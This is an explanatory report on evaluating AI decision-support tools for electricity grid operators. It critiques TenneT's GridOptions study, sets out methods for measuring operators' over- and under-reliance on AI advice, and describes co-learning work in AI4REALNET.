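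Operators had trouble with the substation drawings in the first round and sometimes skipped them in the second. Viebahn and colleagues attribute the skipping to experience, which is plausible, since two of the three second-round operators had done very well. But if TenneT replaces the shortlist with new strategies, all operators will need the drawings again, including those who had difficulty with them.

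Task success in this study measures only whether operators could navigate GridOptions, since the researchers had listed the correct actions in the interface beforehand. An operator could score 100 and still choose a poor strategy for the grid.

The paper describes the figures after the ± signs as standard deviations across users, but two of them cannot be that on a scale from 0 to 100. If four operators scored 100 and the average was 90, the other four averaged 80, so the standard deviation is at least 10, not 6.1. The usability figure has a similar problem. The ±2.0 for trust may therefore also understate how much the operators differed.

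### The System Usability Scale

The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire that researchers have used since the 1980s for systems ranging from websites to machines. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are positive, for example that the system is easy to use, and five are negative, for example that it is needlessly complex.

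A positive statement scores its rating minus 1, and a negative statement scores 5 minus its rating, so each scores between 0 and 4 points. Multiplying the total, at most 40, by 2.5 gives a score out of 100, though this is not a percentage. Someone who answers 3 throughout gets 50. The average across many published studies is around 68, so a system with a score of 60 is somewhat below average.

GridOptions scored an average of 91.7, far above that. Each operator's score is a multiple of 2.5, so the closest the three scores could have been is 90, 92.5 and 92.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.2. The published standard deviation of 0.5 is what the same answers give before they are multiplied by 2.5, so the researchers probably forgot to convert it.

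One statement, that the system was well integrated, accounts for four or five of the ten lost points. The operators gave it only 3s and 4s but rated the other positive statements high. The standard wording refers to how well the functions *within* a system fit together, but the operators may have been thinking of the other programs they use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as a standalone tool that TenneT still has to connect with its other decision support. If the operators meant this missing connection, their modest rating is more useful to the developers than the excellent total, because it identifies something to fix.

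The score also depends heavily on who answered. If the other five operators had each given the tool a 60, the average for all eight would have been about 72, which is close to a typical score. There is no evidence that they would have rated it that low, but at most two of them had perfect results in the walkthrough, and people who struggle with a tool tend to rate it lower.

### Reserved about AI, positive about its potential

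The trust questionnaire gave a score of 69.2, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate and which was the lowest of the favourable scores. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on AI, and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. But they were positive about AI's potential to support their work, even though the researchers describe them as a rather conservative group.

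These differences are lost in a single score, since an operator who has never used AI but would gladly try it could get the same total as one who knows AI well and dislikes it. The questionnaire is also mostly about AI decision support in general, so the 69.2 is not a rating of GridOptions. An operator who is wary of AI may still trust this tool, particularly because its loadings come from the power-system software TenneT uses every day.

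Operators' disagreement about transparency affects how explanations should be designed. If some want to know how a strategy came about and others do not, designing for the average answer would lead to a moderate amount of explanation that suits neither group. Showing details on request would serve both, although the answers don't indicate which details the first group wanted.

The operators answered this questionnaire only once, early in their use of the tool. PNNL's participant changed his view of ACAT after his first run, so TenneT's operators may well have changed theirs too. Viebahn and colleagues leave open whether people who start with little trust in GridOptions come to trust it more by using it. Repeating the same questions after six months would be an easy way to find out.

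### A workload score at the bottom of the scale

A workload score of 0.0 is hard to believe for planning a day's grid operation. If the score is a plain average of the six NASA-TLX scales, all three operators must have chosen the most favourable answer on every scale. If one operator had answered one step higher on one scale, the average would have been about 0.6.

This is an extreme case of a floor effect, in which answers gather at the bottom of a scale and the scale cannot measure differences below that point. GridOptions may have been slightly demanding for one operator and effortless for another, but the questionnaire could not measure that difference.

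A floor effect is a serious weakness in a baseline because it hides later improvements. If TenneT redesigned the dashboard so that operators found a strategy in half the time, the workload score would still be 0.0. Several other measures have the same problem at the top of their scales. Design accuracy cannot rise at all, consistency can rise by 0.7 points and usability by 8.3. Only task success and trust leave much room for improvement.

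Developers can still use the baseline to detect when something has become worse. TenneT has considered extending GridOptions to a larger area, redispatch and other times in the planning process, and each extension would give operators more to compare. If the workload score rose to 30 after one of these extensions was released, the developers would have good reason to look for the cause.

The zero has several possible explanations, which the study cannot distinguish. Using GridOptions may really take very little effort. In their earlier paper on the tool, Viebahn and colleagues explain that they involved operators throughout its development to make the results easy to grasp. The operators may also have known the strategies so well that they had little left to think about. Or they may have rated the program instead of the work, since the instructions as described had them rate "the system",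 whereas NASA-TLX is meant for rating a task.

Harder tasks would probably reduce the floor effect in the scores. The earlier paper shows a day on which one of the tool's strategies removes every overload except in one time step. An operator would have to decide whether to accept that remaining overload, look for another strategy or arrange redispatch outside the tool. A new forecast halfway through, or a telephone call from a substation, would make the task more like a normal shift. The researchers could also time the operators, because times are less prone to a floor effect.

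### What the tasks left out

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that other participants or situations, especially more stressful ones, might have produced different results. They expect people who trust the AI less to check its output more when they have time. Because the operators made few mistakes, the study also gives little information about how easily someone can recover from one.

They also acknowledge that GridOptions never offered a less than ideal solution in the test. This matters because their paper says the tool reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because it presents evidence for and against several options. That claim rests on the tool's design, and the evaluation did not test it. The neutral answers about relying on AI do not settle the matter either, since an operator who gives a neutral answer may still accept the first strategy in the list at the end of a long shift.

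The lack of a comparison is the most important gap, and the researchers do not discuss it at length. High usability means operators could work with GridOptions easily, but they may have managed just as well with their usual methods. The evidence that the tool helps comes from calculations. According to the earlier paper, simple strategies from GridOptions often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. That would bring a line at 112% of its limit down to roughly 90 to 100%, which would usually be enough. The paper also reports a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but gives no figures.

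These calculations compare strategies without showing what an operator would have done. An operator might have found an equally good strategy by hand that day, or might have rejected the tool's best one because of a maintenance crew. The calculations also assume that the forecast is right. The developers planned to check strategies afterwards against the real state of the grid, because day-ahead data usually contains errors.

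### TenneT as the evaluator of its own tool

TenneT developed GridOptions, employs all its users and led its evaluation. Two of the paper's five authors were at TenneT, including Viebahn, who was also first author of the earlier paper on the tool. One of these two was also at Fontys University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, as was a third author. The other two were at Linköping University in Sweden. This arrangement can bias the results even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers tend to write tasks that their tool handles well, because they built it with those tasks in mind. Operators may judge a program generously if colleagues have spent years on it, especially if they helped to shape it themselves. And in a group of eight, nobody can be sure that their answers will stay anonymous.

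The operators' reserved answers about AI suggest that they were not simply trying to please. But it is easier to be reserved about AI in general than about a colleague's dashboard, and their answers about the dashboard were close to perfect. The paper omits the tasks and questionnaires for lack of space, although the researchers offer to share them on request. Without them, readers cannot judge how hard the sub-tasks were or whether the wording of the questions encouraged favourable answers.

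An entirely independent study would be difficult to arrange because control rooms admit few outsiders, and even Koster could not get operators' time to test a mock-up. More realistically, outside researchers could write the tasks and run the sessions, while TenneT provides the operators and the room. The university researchers may have done this, but the paper doesn't specify who ran the sessions.

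There is still a good case for such a small evaluation, because the control room is short of staff and a more thorough trial might never have taken place. This one needed only 11 sessions and mostly ready-made questionnaires. If TenneT repeats the same tasks with the same operators after each release, it can follow each person over time, which is more informative than a single comparison between different people. That plan depends on keeping some tasks unchanged and adding harder ones, so that there is still something to measure in the next round.

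### Signs of use since then

The evaluation recorded operators' opinions after some use of GridOptions. Figures on how much they used it afterwards would be a stronger test of acceptance, but none appear to be public as of late 2026. Koster's October 2025 thesis mentions that operators consulted the tool, but not how often they did so or how often they adopted a strategy.

Publications from 2026 deal mainly with next steps. Koster and colleagues note that GridOptions still offers only one-way assistance and propose a more interactive version. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* takes its four objectives from GridOptions but makes no numerical comparison with the tool. TenneT is evidently still investing in the approach, which suggests that the company has confidence in it but does not show that operators rely on the tool.

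Westerbeck and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance when they asked operators whether they would switch to proposed topologies. The operators' objections led to constraints such as voltage angle limits and coordination with neighbouring grids. The share of proposals that operators would have carried out would be just as informative, and TenneT could collect it for GridOptions without more sessions. The tool already stores its strategies in a database, and the control room's systems record switch positions. Comparing the two would show on which days the grid followed a proposed strategy. A short note from the operator on the other days would help distinguish rejected strategies from those nobody had looked at.

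## Testing whether operators rely on the assistant too much or too little

Comparing TenneT's switching records with the strategies that GridOptions proposed would show how often operators followed the tool, but not how often they should have. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where they know that the advice is wrong and what the operator would have decided without it.

### Why trust and acceptance are not enough

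*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It concludes that trust ratings do not measure this. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it. TenneT's trust score of 69.2 therefore does not show how much over-reliance there was, if any.

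Acceptance rates measure how often people follow advice, but they do not separate good advice from bad. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that prison staff in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. Most of that agreement may concern inmates whom the software correctly rated as low-risk, but the acceptance rate cannot show whether it does. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the clinicians differed in how appropriately they relied on it.

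### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, ten operators each handle 20 simulated overloads with an assistant that recommends one remedy for each. The recommendation is right in 160 of the 200 decisions and wrong in 40.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 152 | 8 (under-reliance) | 160 |
| Advice wrong | 26 (over-reliance) | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

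The table gives three rates:

- **Acceptance:** 178 of 200, or 89%
- **Over-reliance:** 26 of 40, or 65%
- **Under-reliance:** 8 of 160, or 5%

Each reliance rate has its own denominator. Dividing the 26 by all 200 decisions would give a harmless-looking 13%, which would fall further if the researchers planted fewer errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, for this reason, researchers often measure reliance on good and bad output separately.

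The gap between the two rows measures how well people tell good advice from bad. These operators followed 95% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. People who accepted everything would have a gap of zero. In a collision-avoidance experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed 75.3% of right recommendations and 56.6% of wrong ones, a gap of 19 points.

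Suppose the same operators solve 75% of comparable overloads correctly without the assistant. If following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both give correct decisions, they make 152 + 14 = 166 correct decisions with it, or 83%. Reporting only overall accuracy would make the assistant look like a success, but accuracy falls from 75% to 35% when the advice is wrong. Compared with working alone, the operators make 32 more correct decisions when the advice is right and 16 fewer when it is wrong.

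Whether the assistant helps overall depends on how often it errs in real use. At these rates, it would lower overall accuracy if it were wrong in more than a third of cases. If it were wrong in 2%, operators would reach about 94% accuracy. But a single bad switching action could do more damage than many good ones prevent, so researchers should also report how severe the resulting overloads were.

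The example leaves out that most overloads have several acceptable remedies. An operator who rejects right advice may find an equally good plan, and one who rejects wrong advice may choose another bad one. Researchers can therefore record whether the operator followed the advice and separately run a contingency analysis on the final decision, using the true state of the simulated grid.

Advice can also be mediocre, such as a redispatch that clears the overload at twice the necessary cost. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend testing how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Penalty scores like PNNL's would suit such a test better than a right-or-wrong score.

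### What the operator would have done alone

Some of the 26 operators' decisions that followed wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. To separate these, most experimenters ask for a decision first, then show the advice and let the person revise the decision. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. The 200 invented decisions might then divide as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Correct in the end |
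|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 118 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 2 |

Researchers calculate two measures from such data. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice, here 12 of 30, or 40%. These operators made good use of right advice but were poor at resisting wrong advice.

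Neither measure uses the last two rows. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. On a grid, though, an operator could replace one bad remedy with a different bad one from the assistant, so researchers should record each remedy as well as whether it was right.

Asking operators for a first answer before they see the recommendation also changes the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Deciding first slightly reduced over-reliance in the experiments Miller draws on, so over-reliance may be lower in such a trial than in a control room where the recommendation appears together with the alarm. Alternatively, operators can solve matched cases without the assistant. This doesn't affect their behaviour with the assistant, but it gives only an average baseline instead of one for each decision.

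Operators' unaided answers may also vary from day to day. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the "automated" advice was sometimes the controller's own earlier solution to the same problem, and controllers rejected these solutions in 25% of cases. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) later examined whether controllers were inconsistent over time or biased against advice from a machine. A grid trial could separate these explanations by giving operators a few cases twice without the assistant. If operators change their own remedy in a quarter of those cases, a 25% rejection rate is weak evidence that they distrust the assistant.

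### Planting wrong advice

Researchers can plant wrong advice safely only in a simulator. The flaw has to be plausible, and operators must be able to detect it from the information available to them. If they can't, following the advice doesn't show that they rely on the assistant too much.

Faulty data is a realistic source of such flaws. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on congestion assistants, notes that missing or incorrect data is common in real networks. Researchers could recreate TenneT's case of the undeclared 70 MW. The assistant would calculate its plan correctly from the false forecast, while another screen showed the measured output.

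The planted advice must also be wrong in the operators' own judgement, which is hard to establish. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested an assistant that helps pilots choose an airport when they cannot reach their destination. In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool recommended Casablanca. Four pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would prefer Faro or Tenerife, so the researchers expected others to resist the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the trial chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Without the unaided group, the result could have looked like heavy over-reliance on the tool.

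#### How often

A good assistant may be wrong so rarely that a realistic trial would be impractical. At an error rate of 2%, an operator would see one wrong recommendation in 50 on average. Experimenters therefore plant more errors, but this can change the behavior they are trying to measure. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* identifies reliability as a key factor in how much operators rely on automation. An operator who catches three errors in an hour will probably check the next recommendation more carefully than they would at work, so the trial will understate over-reliance.

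Studies in other fields have used different error rates for the AI's advice. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, first gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions to establish the software's credibility. The next 40 mammograms included 12 with wrong suggestions. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had people approve or abort simulated Mars landings with an AI that was always right in one study and right 60% of the time in another. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* used two series of cases in which more than half the recommendations were wrong. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* kept the error rate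 at 10% while people judged whether aircraft would come too close to each other.

| Study | Participants | Decisions per person | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 professional pilots, 24 of them with AI | 3 | 1 deliberately flawed case |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 50 | 12 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, less reliable AI | 90 people recruited online | 10 | 4 |
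| *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* | Clinicians, mostly nurses | 21 in each series | 11 in each series |
| *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* | 24 people | 2,400, some without the aid | 10% of aided decisions |

The 10% rate is the most realistic of these, but it requires a task that people can repeat thousands of times. If a congestion problem takes ten minutes, an operator would need 400 hours to work through 2,400 of them.

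Wariness may not build up as simply as this suggests. The clinicians accepted 50% of wrong recommendations overall, but only 28 of 68 responses (41%) accepted the first wrong one. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so this does not show that people became less careful, but it is a reason to report results by each case's position in the sequence instead of assuming a steady trend. Researchers should also report missing answers separately. The clinician study counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, although running out of time is not the same as rejecting a recommendation.

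A grid trial could start with a run of sound recommendations and then include one or two flawed ones. It could report how each operator responds to the first flawed recommendation separately, because that is the only one operators see before the trial has given them a reason to be suspicious.

Random errors and errors with a pattern test different skills. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, the unreliable AI failed under one condition, which participants had to discover. Those who saw information about the situation before the AI's judgement were better at recognising when the AI was wrong. On a grid, the assistant might fail whenever wind power shifts from west to east. Operators could learn to watch for that pattern, but they could not learn to predict random errors.

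Operators can also rely too much on an assistant by assuming that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people who use automation act on its wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. To test for the second error with an assistant that gives warnings, researchers should include an overload that it misses, then compare how many operators find the overload with and without the assistant.

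#### What to tell participants

Researchers can truthfully tell participants what data the assistant uses and that it can be wrong, without giving the number or timing of errors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, told their pilots that the AI used only the information shown in its table. Announcing that some of the advice is wrong will make participants hunt for the errors, while describing the assistant as reliable misleads them about what the experiment is testing. Researchers can discuss the planted errors with participants afterwards.

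*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular drills with planted errors. In its hypothetical military example, operators who fail to report the errors count as potentially over-reliant, and the organisation might respond with a checklist for reviewing the AI's analysis. Such drills would make operators expect errors, which is useful in training but would distort a measurement of their reliance.

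In a small control room, anonymity is hard to guarantee, so individual results should stay with outside researchers. Operators also talk to each other at every handover, so the first participant could warn the other seven about the false forecast unless each gets a different version of it.

### No published grid trial has tested this

None of the published trials with grid operators or engineers measured over-reliance. TenneT's evaluation included no poor advice. PNNL's participant received recommendations that he considered poor, but he was free to ignore ACAT, and the published results do not classify its recommendations as right or wrong or list which ones he followed.

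AI4REALNET's test protocols cover trust, workload and user experience, but CORDIS mentions no measure of how operators respond to wrong advice. The project has software that simulates cyberattacks and failures to test how robust its AI agents are. Researchers could use the same software to give the assistant bad data while an operator works with it.

Trials in other control rooms often have the same gap. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI advice and some without. Those with advice reacted faster and reported less workload, but performed worse overall. They also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract describes an improvement.

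Lower awareness would fit over-reliance, but the trial could not detect over-reliance because the researchers treated the AI's suggested control values as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error. A participant who copied every value without thinking would have had a perfect score. Larger departures were associated with worse outcomes, which the researchers took as support for the AI's values, but participants who were already struggling may also have departed from the advice more often.

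DLR (2025), the German aerospace centre, tested 21 commercial pilots in three simulated flight situations, both with and without an assistant, which has the advantage of comparing the same people under both conditions. It recorded their attention, decisions, workload and trust, but does not mention giving them deliberately wrong advice.

### Do option sets reduce over-reliance?

Viebahn and colleagues claim that evaluative AI such as GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The claim is untested but plausible. Operators can simply accept or reject a single recommendation, but when given several plans they have to compare them before choosing, which may reveal a plan's weaknesses. An operator who dislikes one plan can also choose another instead of abandoning the tool.

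The closest published test of this argument is Zhang and colleagues' study with pilots. In its last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The assistant ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three, showing the weather, runway and fuel figures for each and marking possible problems in yellow or red. Hanover, which had good ground connections to Hamburg, ranked first. But the assistant had no data on traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the airport was running out of room.

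Each pilot used one of four versions:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports without AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Coloured hints throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from the table without AI (one-sided p = 0.02). The estimated risk was six times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Each pilot also faced only one such case.

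Seeing three options with supporting data did not protect most of these pilots, probably because the tool had calculated all three without the missing fact. Showing several plans can help when one is flawed and another is sound, but if the data they share is flawed, every plan may look better than it is. For example, an operator would not discover a forecast error by comparing 25 strategies that GridOptions had calculated from that same forecast.

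The colours also misled some pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots judged these runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, even in the version without recommendations. GridOptions uses the same colours, so an operator might avoid a sound plan because of one harmless red figure.

The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This supports Miller's view that people should form and test their own ideas, but two pilots are weak evidence. The trial is also an imperfect test of option sets, because the tool ranked its airports and gave no evidence against Hanover. It suggests that a ranked shortlist is not enough, but an unranked set with real objections might still work.

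A grid trial could test this by giving operators no assistant, a single plan, or an unranked set that includes the same plan. In some cases, all the advice would be sound. In others, the plan shown to both assisted groups would require switching at substation North, where a maintenance crew is working. In the rest, a false forecast would affect every plan. If the argument for option sets is right, operators shown the set should choose the North plan less often than operators shown it alone. There is little reason to expect the set to help when the forecast is false.

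The two-by-two table needs adjusting for such a trial. Almost any choice from a long list counts as following the assistant, so researchers should also record whether the chosen plan was sound. Operators must be able to reject all the plans. The flawed plan should appear at the top in only some cases, because otherwise a habit of taking the first plan would look like a judgement about its quality.

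The same design could test other additions to the screen, such as the uncertainty measures that Leyli-abadi and colleagues want for GridOptions. However, Raees and Papangelis's review lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A more transparent display did not help in the collision-avoidance experiment either. People followed 60.6% of wrong advice with it and 51.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

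### What transfers to grid operators

The rates from these experiments do not transfer to grid operators. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often doing tasks unrelated to their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the tendency to over-rely varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Grid operators are accountable for outcomes and routinely check software in a simulation, so they may reject more bad advice than online volunteers, except where the simulation uses the same false data as the assistant.

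Experience probably gives some protection against following wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures lack an unaided baseline, but the very experienced radiologists evidently still followed many wrong suggestions. TenneT's senior operators handle congestion regularly, whereas half of Zhang and colleagues' pilots had carried out at most one or two diversions. The pilots also decided without the colleague who would normally sit beside them.

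Pilots over-relied on the tool in the least urgent of their three scenarios, which is the most relevant result for day-ahead planning. They had time to think about the traffic, but most of those given only recommendations did not. An operator who plans tomorrow's switching in a quiet hour could miss the maintenance crew in the same way.

The pilots had used their assistant for less than 90 minutes, whereas a grid operator may get sound advice from the same tool every day for months. In that time, operators may learn the tool's weaknesses, but they may also stop looking for them.

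## Testing whether operators and AI learn from each other

If the assistant learns from the operator's choices, months of daily use could change both of them. The European project AI4REALNET aims for this kind of co-learning, in which both improve. Ricardo Bessa of the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC coordinates the project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million.

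Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes the project's two grid cases. In the first, the assistant helps operators find and manage congestion. In the second, it moves from simulation towards real conditions and has to alert the operator when its data is too limited for it to act alone.

By late 2026, the project had published methods for operators and AI to learn from each other, software for trials, and results from simulations. It does not appear to have published any measurement of what either learned from the other.

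### How the AI could learn from operators

An operator who receives a proposal can accept it, reject it or change it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that co-learning may need this arrangement, even in control rooms where the AI could do more of the work. A change gives the software more information than the other two responses, because it contains the plan the operator preferred. An operator may accept a plan merely because it is good enough, and a rejection doesn't show what was wrong with it.

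AI4REALNET works on several ways of learning from such data. The simplest is imitation learning, which trains a model to choose what an expert chose in the same situation. A basic version treats the expert's action as the only right answer. A version with "soft labels" gives several acceptable actions different weights, which suits a grid where most overloads have more than one remedy. According to CORDIS, the project's soft-label agent outperformed agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but this comparison was between programs. The expert can also be a program, such as a slow one that simulates every possible switching action, so success with imitation learning does not show that an AI can learn from people.

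Preference learning uses choices between options. In the example of the overload at 18:00, plan A takes two switchings and leaves a highest loading of 93%, while plan B takes six and leaves 88%. Both are free. Suppose the software assumes that the operator gives each plan a penalty:

penalty = highest loading in % + *k* × number of switchings

The unknown *k* measures how much the operator dislikes switching. A common formula then gives the probability that the operator chooses plan B:

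P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(penalty of B − penalty of A))

If *k* is 1, the penalties are 95 for A and 94 for B, and the operator has a 73% probability of choosing B. If *k* is 2, the penalties are 97 and 100, and the probability falls to about 5%. A choice of B is therefore strong evidence that *k* is closer to 1 than to 2, and the software's estimate becomes more precise with more choices.

The operator's choice of B is misleading evidence in this case, because a maintenance crew working at substation North had ruled out plan A. The software has no data on the crew, so it treats the choice as a sign that the operator does not mind switching. The next day, with the crew gone, it ranks plans with six switchings too high. More data would not help much if operators often have reasons that the software cannot observe. A short menu for rejected plans, with entries such as "maintenance", "too many switchings"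 and "forecast doubtful", would prevent many of these mistakes, though choosing an entry takes the operator a few seconds each time.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to a sequence of actions. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. An operator who leaves a line at 97% for an hour before ordering redispatch may want to save money, expect the wind to drop, or have been busy with a phone call, so many different rewards fit the same record. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Poiani and colleagues, which CORDIS lists among the project's publications, reports that watching several experts of unequal skill can reduce this ambiguity. The paper is not a trial with grid operators, but for a control room its result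 would be a reason to collect data from regular operators as well as the best senior ones.

### How operators could learn from the AI

An assistant can give good advice for years without teaching anybody anything. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, compare it to a teacher who tells students the answer to a difficult maths problem. The students have the answer but still cannot solve the next problem. Hamouche and colleagues, who work on AI4REALNET, therefore want the software to support learning deliberately, in four ways:

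- **Transparency:** the assistant provides information or explains something.
- **Exploration:** it lets operators test their own ideas, for instance in a simulation.
- **Animation:** it prompts operators to think, by asking a question or pointing out an anomaly.
- **Mirroring:** it shows operators patterns in their own behaviour.

The paper also lists four skills that operators should improve. The first three are the levels of situation awareness described by the psychologist Mica Endsley: perceiving the important signals, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The fourth is making the decision.

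Hamouche and colleagues describe the learning process using a cycle from the educational theorist David Kolb. People have an experience, reflect on it, draw a general idea from it and try the idea out, which leads to a new experience. The paper lists possible AI functions for each phase and each skill, with short examples from network control.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions mainly helps operators make decisions, and that its current version does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. They suggest that it could alert operators when it recommends a remedy they have never seen, or prompt them to say whether a recommendation is consistent with what they know about the grid.

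Based on research elsewhere, Hamouche and colleagues assume that people normally do not understand AI suggestions for complex problems or engage with the explanations. This may be too pessimistic about grid operators, whom Koster saw testing remedies in simulations before acting. An operator who tests every recommendation this way already explores the grid a little each time. The assumption seems more likely to hold for an operator who has used the same tool for a year and no longer checks its recommendations.

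### One overload through a full cycle

The overload at 18:00, with all details invented, shows how the operator and the AI might learn from the same event. The crew at North rules out plan A, so the operator carries out plan B. At 17:50, wind power shifts from the west of the grid to the east. If a line now failed, its neighbour would carry 104% of its limit instead of the predicted 88%. The operator quickly orders some redispatch, which lowers that figure to 98%.

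| Phase | What the operator does | How the assistant supports this | What the AI could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Sees plan B become unsafe and corrects it | Shows which lines the wind shift affects (transparency) | The operator had to correct plan B |
| Reflection | Replays the event after the shift | Compares the expected and actual loading and asks what the expectation was based on (animation, mirroring) | Plan A was impossible because of the crew |
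| General idea | Writes a rule: if forecasts disagree about the wind, have redispatch ready before splitting South | Finds earlier days on which the rule would have helped or failed (transparency, exploration) | A possible rule for ranking plans |
| Experiment | Tests the rule on other days in a simulator | Recalculates the flows for each test (exploration) | The conditions under which the rule works |

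Hamouche and colleagues cover only the operator's side, so the last column is an addition. It shows why the AI should not update itself immediately after the event. At 17:50, the record contains only the operator's choice of plan B and later correction to it, from which the AI could wrongly learn to avoid plan B altogether. The reason for rejecting plan A becomes clear during the replay, and the limits of the new rule become clear only during the experiments.

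The operator would probably have time for only the first row during the shift. A question about the operator's reasoning would be a nuisance while they were still dealing with the overload. The replay and the experiments fit better into a quiet hour or a training day, so the TSO has to pay for the time.

The intraday planning that Koster and colleagues propose may be a good compromise. Each round of refinement is like a small learning cycle, because the operator forms an idea about the grid and quickly sees whether it works, with hours to spare. But the approach was designed for teaming, which does not guarantee that the operator or the AI learns.

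For mirroring, Hamouche and colleagues suggest showing operators heat maps of where they looked, how optimistic or pessimistic their predictions were, and examples of colleagues' successful strategies. This feedback could be very useful because people rarely notice their own blind spots. However, in a group of eight, everyone can guess whose strategy is on the screen, and operators may fear that their employer will use the records to assess them. If they behave more cautiously as a result, the AI learns from behaviour that isn't typical of their work. Before a trial starts, operators would need a firm agreement about who may see these data.

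### The software for the trials

A trial of co-learning needs a simulated grid where operators' mistakes do no real damage, an interface they can work with, and an AI that receives their responses. AI4REALNET combines existing software for this. Grid2Op simulates the grid in steps, usually five minutes each. InteractiveAI, the interface from the CAB project, displays the state of the grid, a timeline of events, risk notifications, and the AI's suggestions. The operator adopts a suggestion or does something else, Grid2Op calculates the consequences, and the interface shows the new state. Because the software can record every step, researchers could reconstruct what the operator saw before each decision.

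The project has packaged these parts with its AI agents under the name AINETUS. Bessa's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS*, list agents trained by reinforcement learning, a co-learning component, functions that predict when an agent will fail, and a fast program for calculating power flows. He planned to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to publish releases in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027.

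AINETUS is now a project of LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, so it can continue after the European funding ends. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists it at the "sandbox" stage, the foundation's entry level. Its developers are working on congestion first, then voltage control and alarm management. Other TSOs can use the code to run their own trials. If several companies used the same scenarios and recorded the same data, researchers could compare their results much more easily than they can compare those from PNNL and TenneT.

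Another component would adjust the AI to the operator's condition. AI4Europe's *AI4REALNET Human Assessment Module* describes software that estimates stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram, using a model fitted to each person. The system could then change the AI's level of autonomy without asking the operator. The developers expect this to increase trust and acceptance, but it could also reduce them, since operators may dislike a system that takes over tasks based on their heart signals. These signals are also hard to interpret, as PNNL's trial showed.

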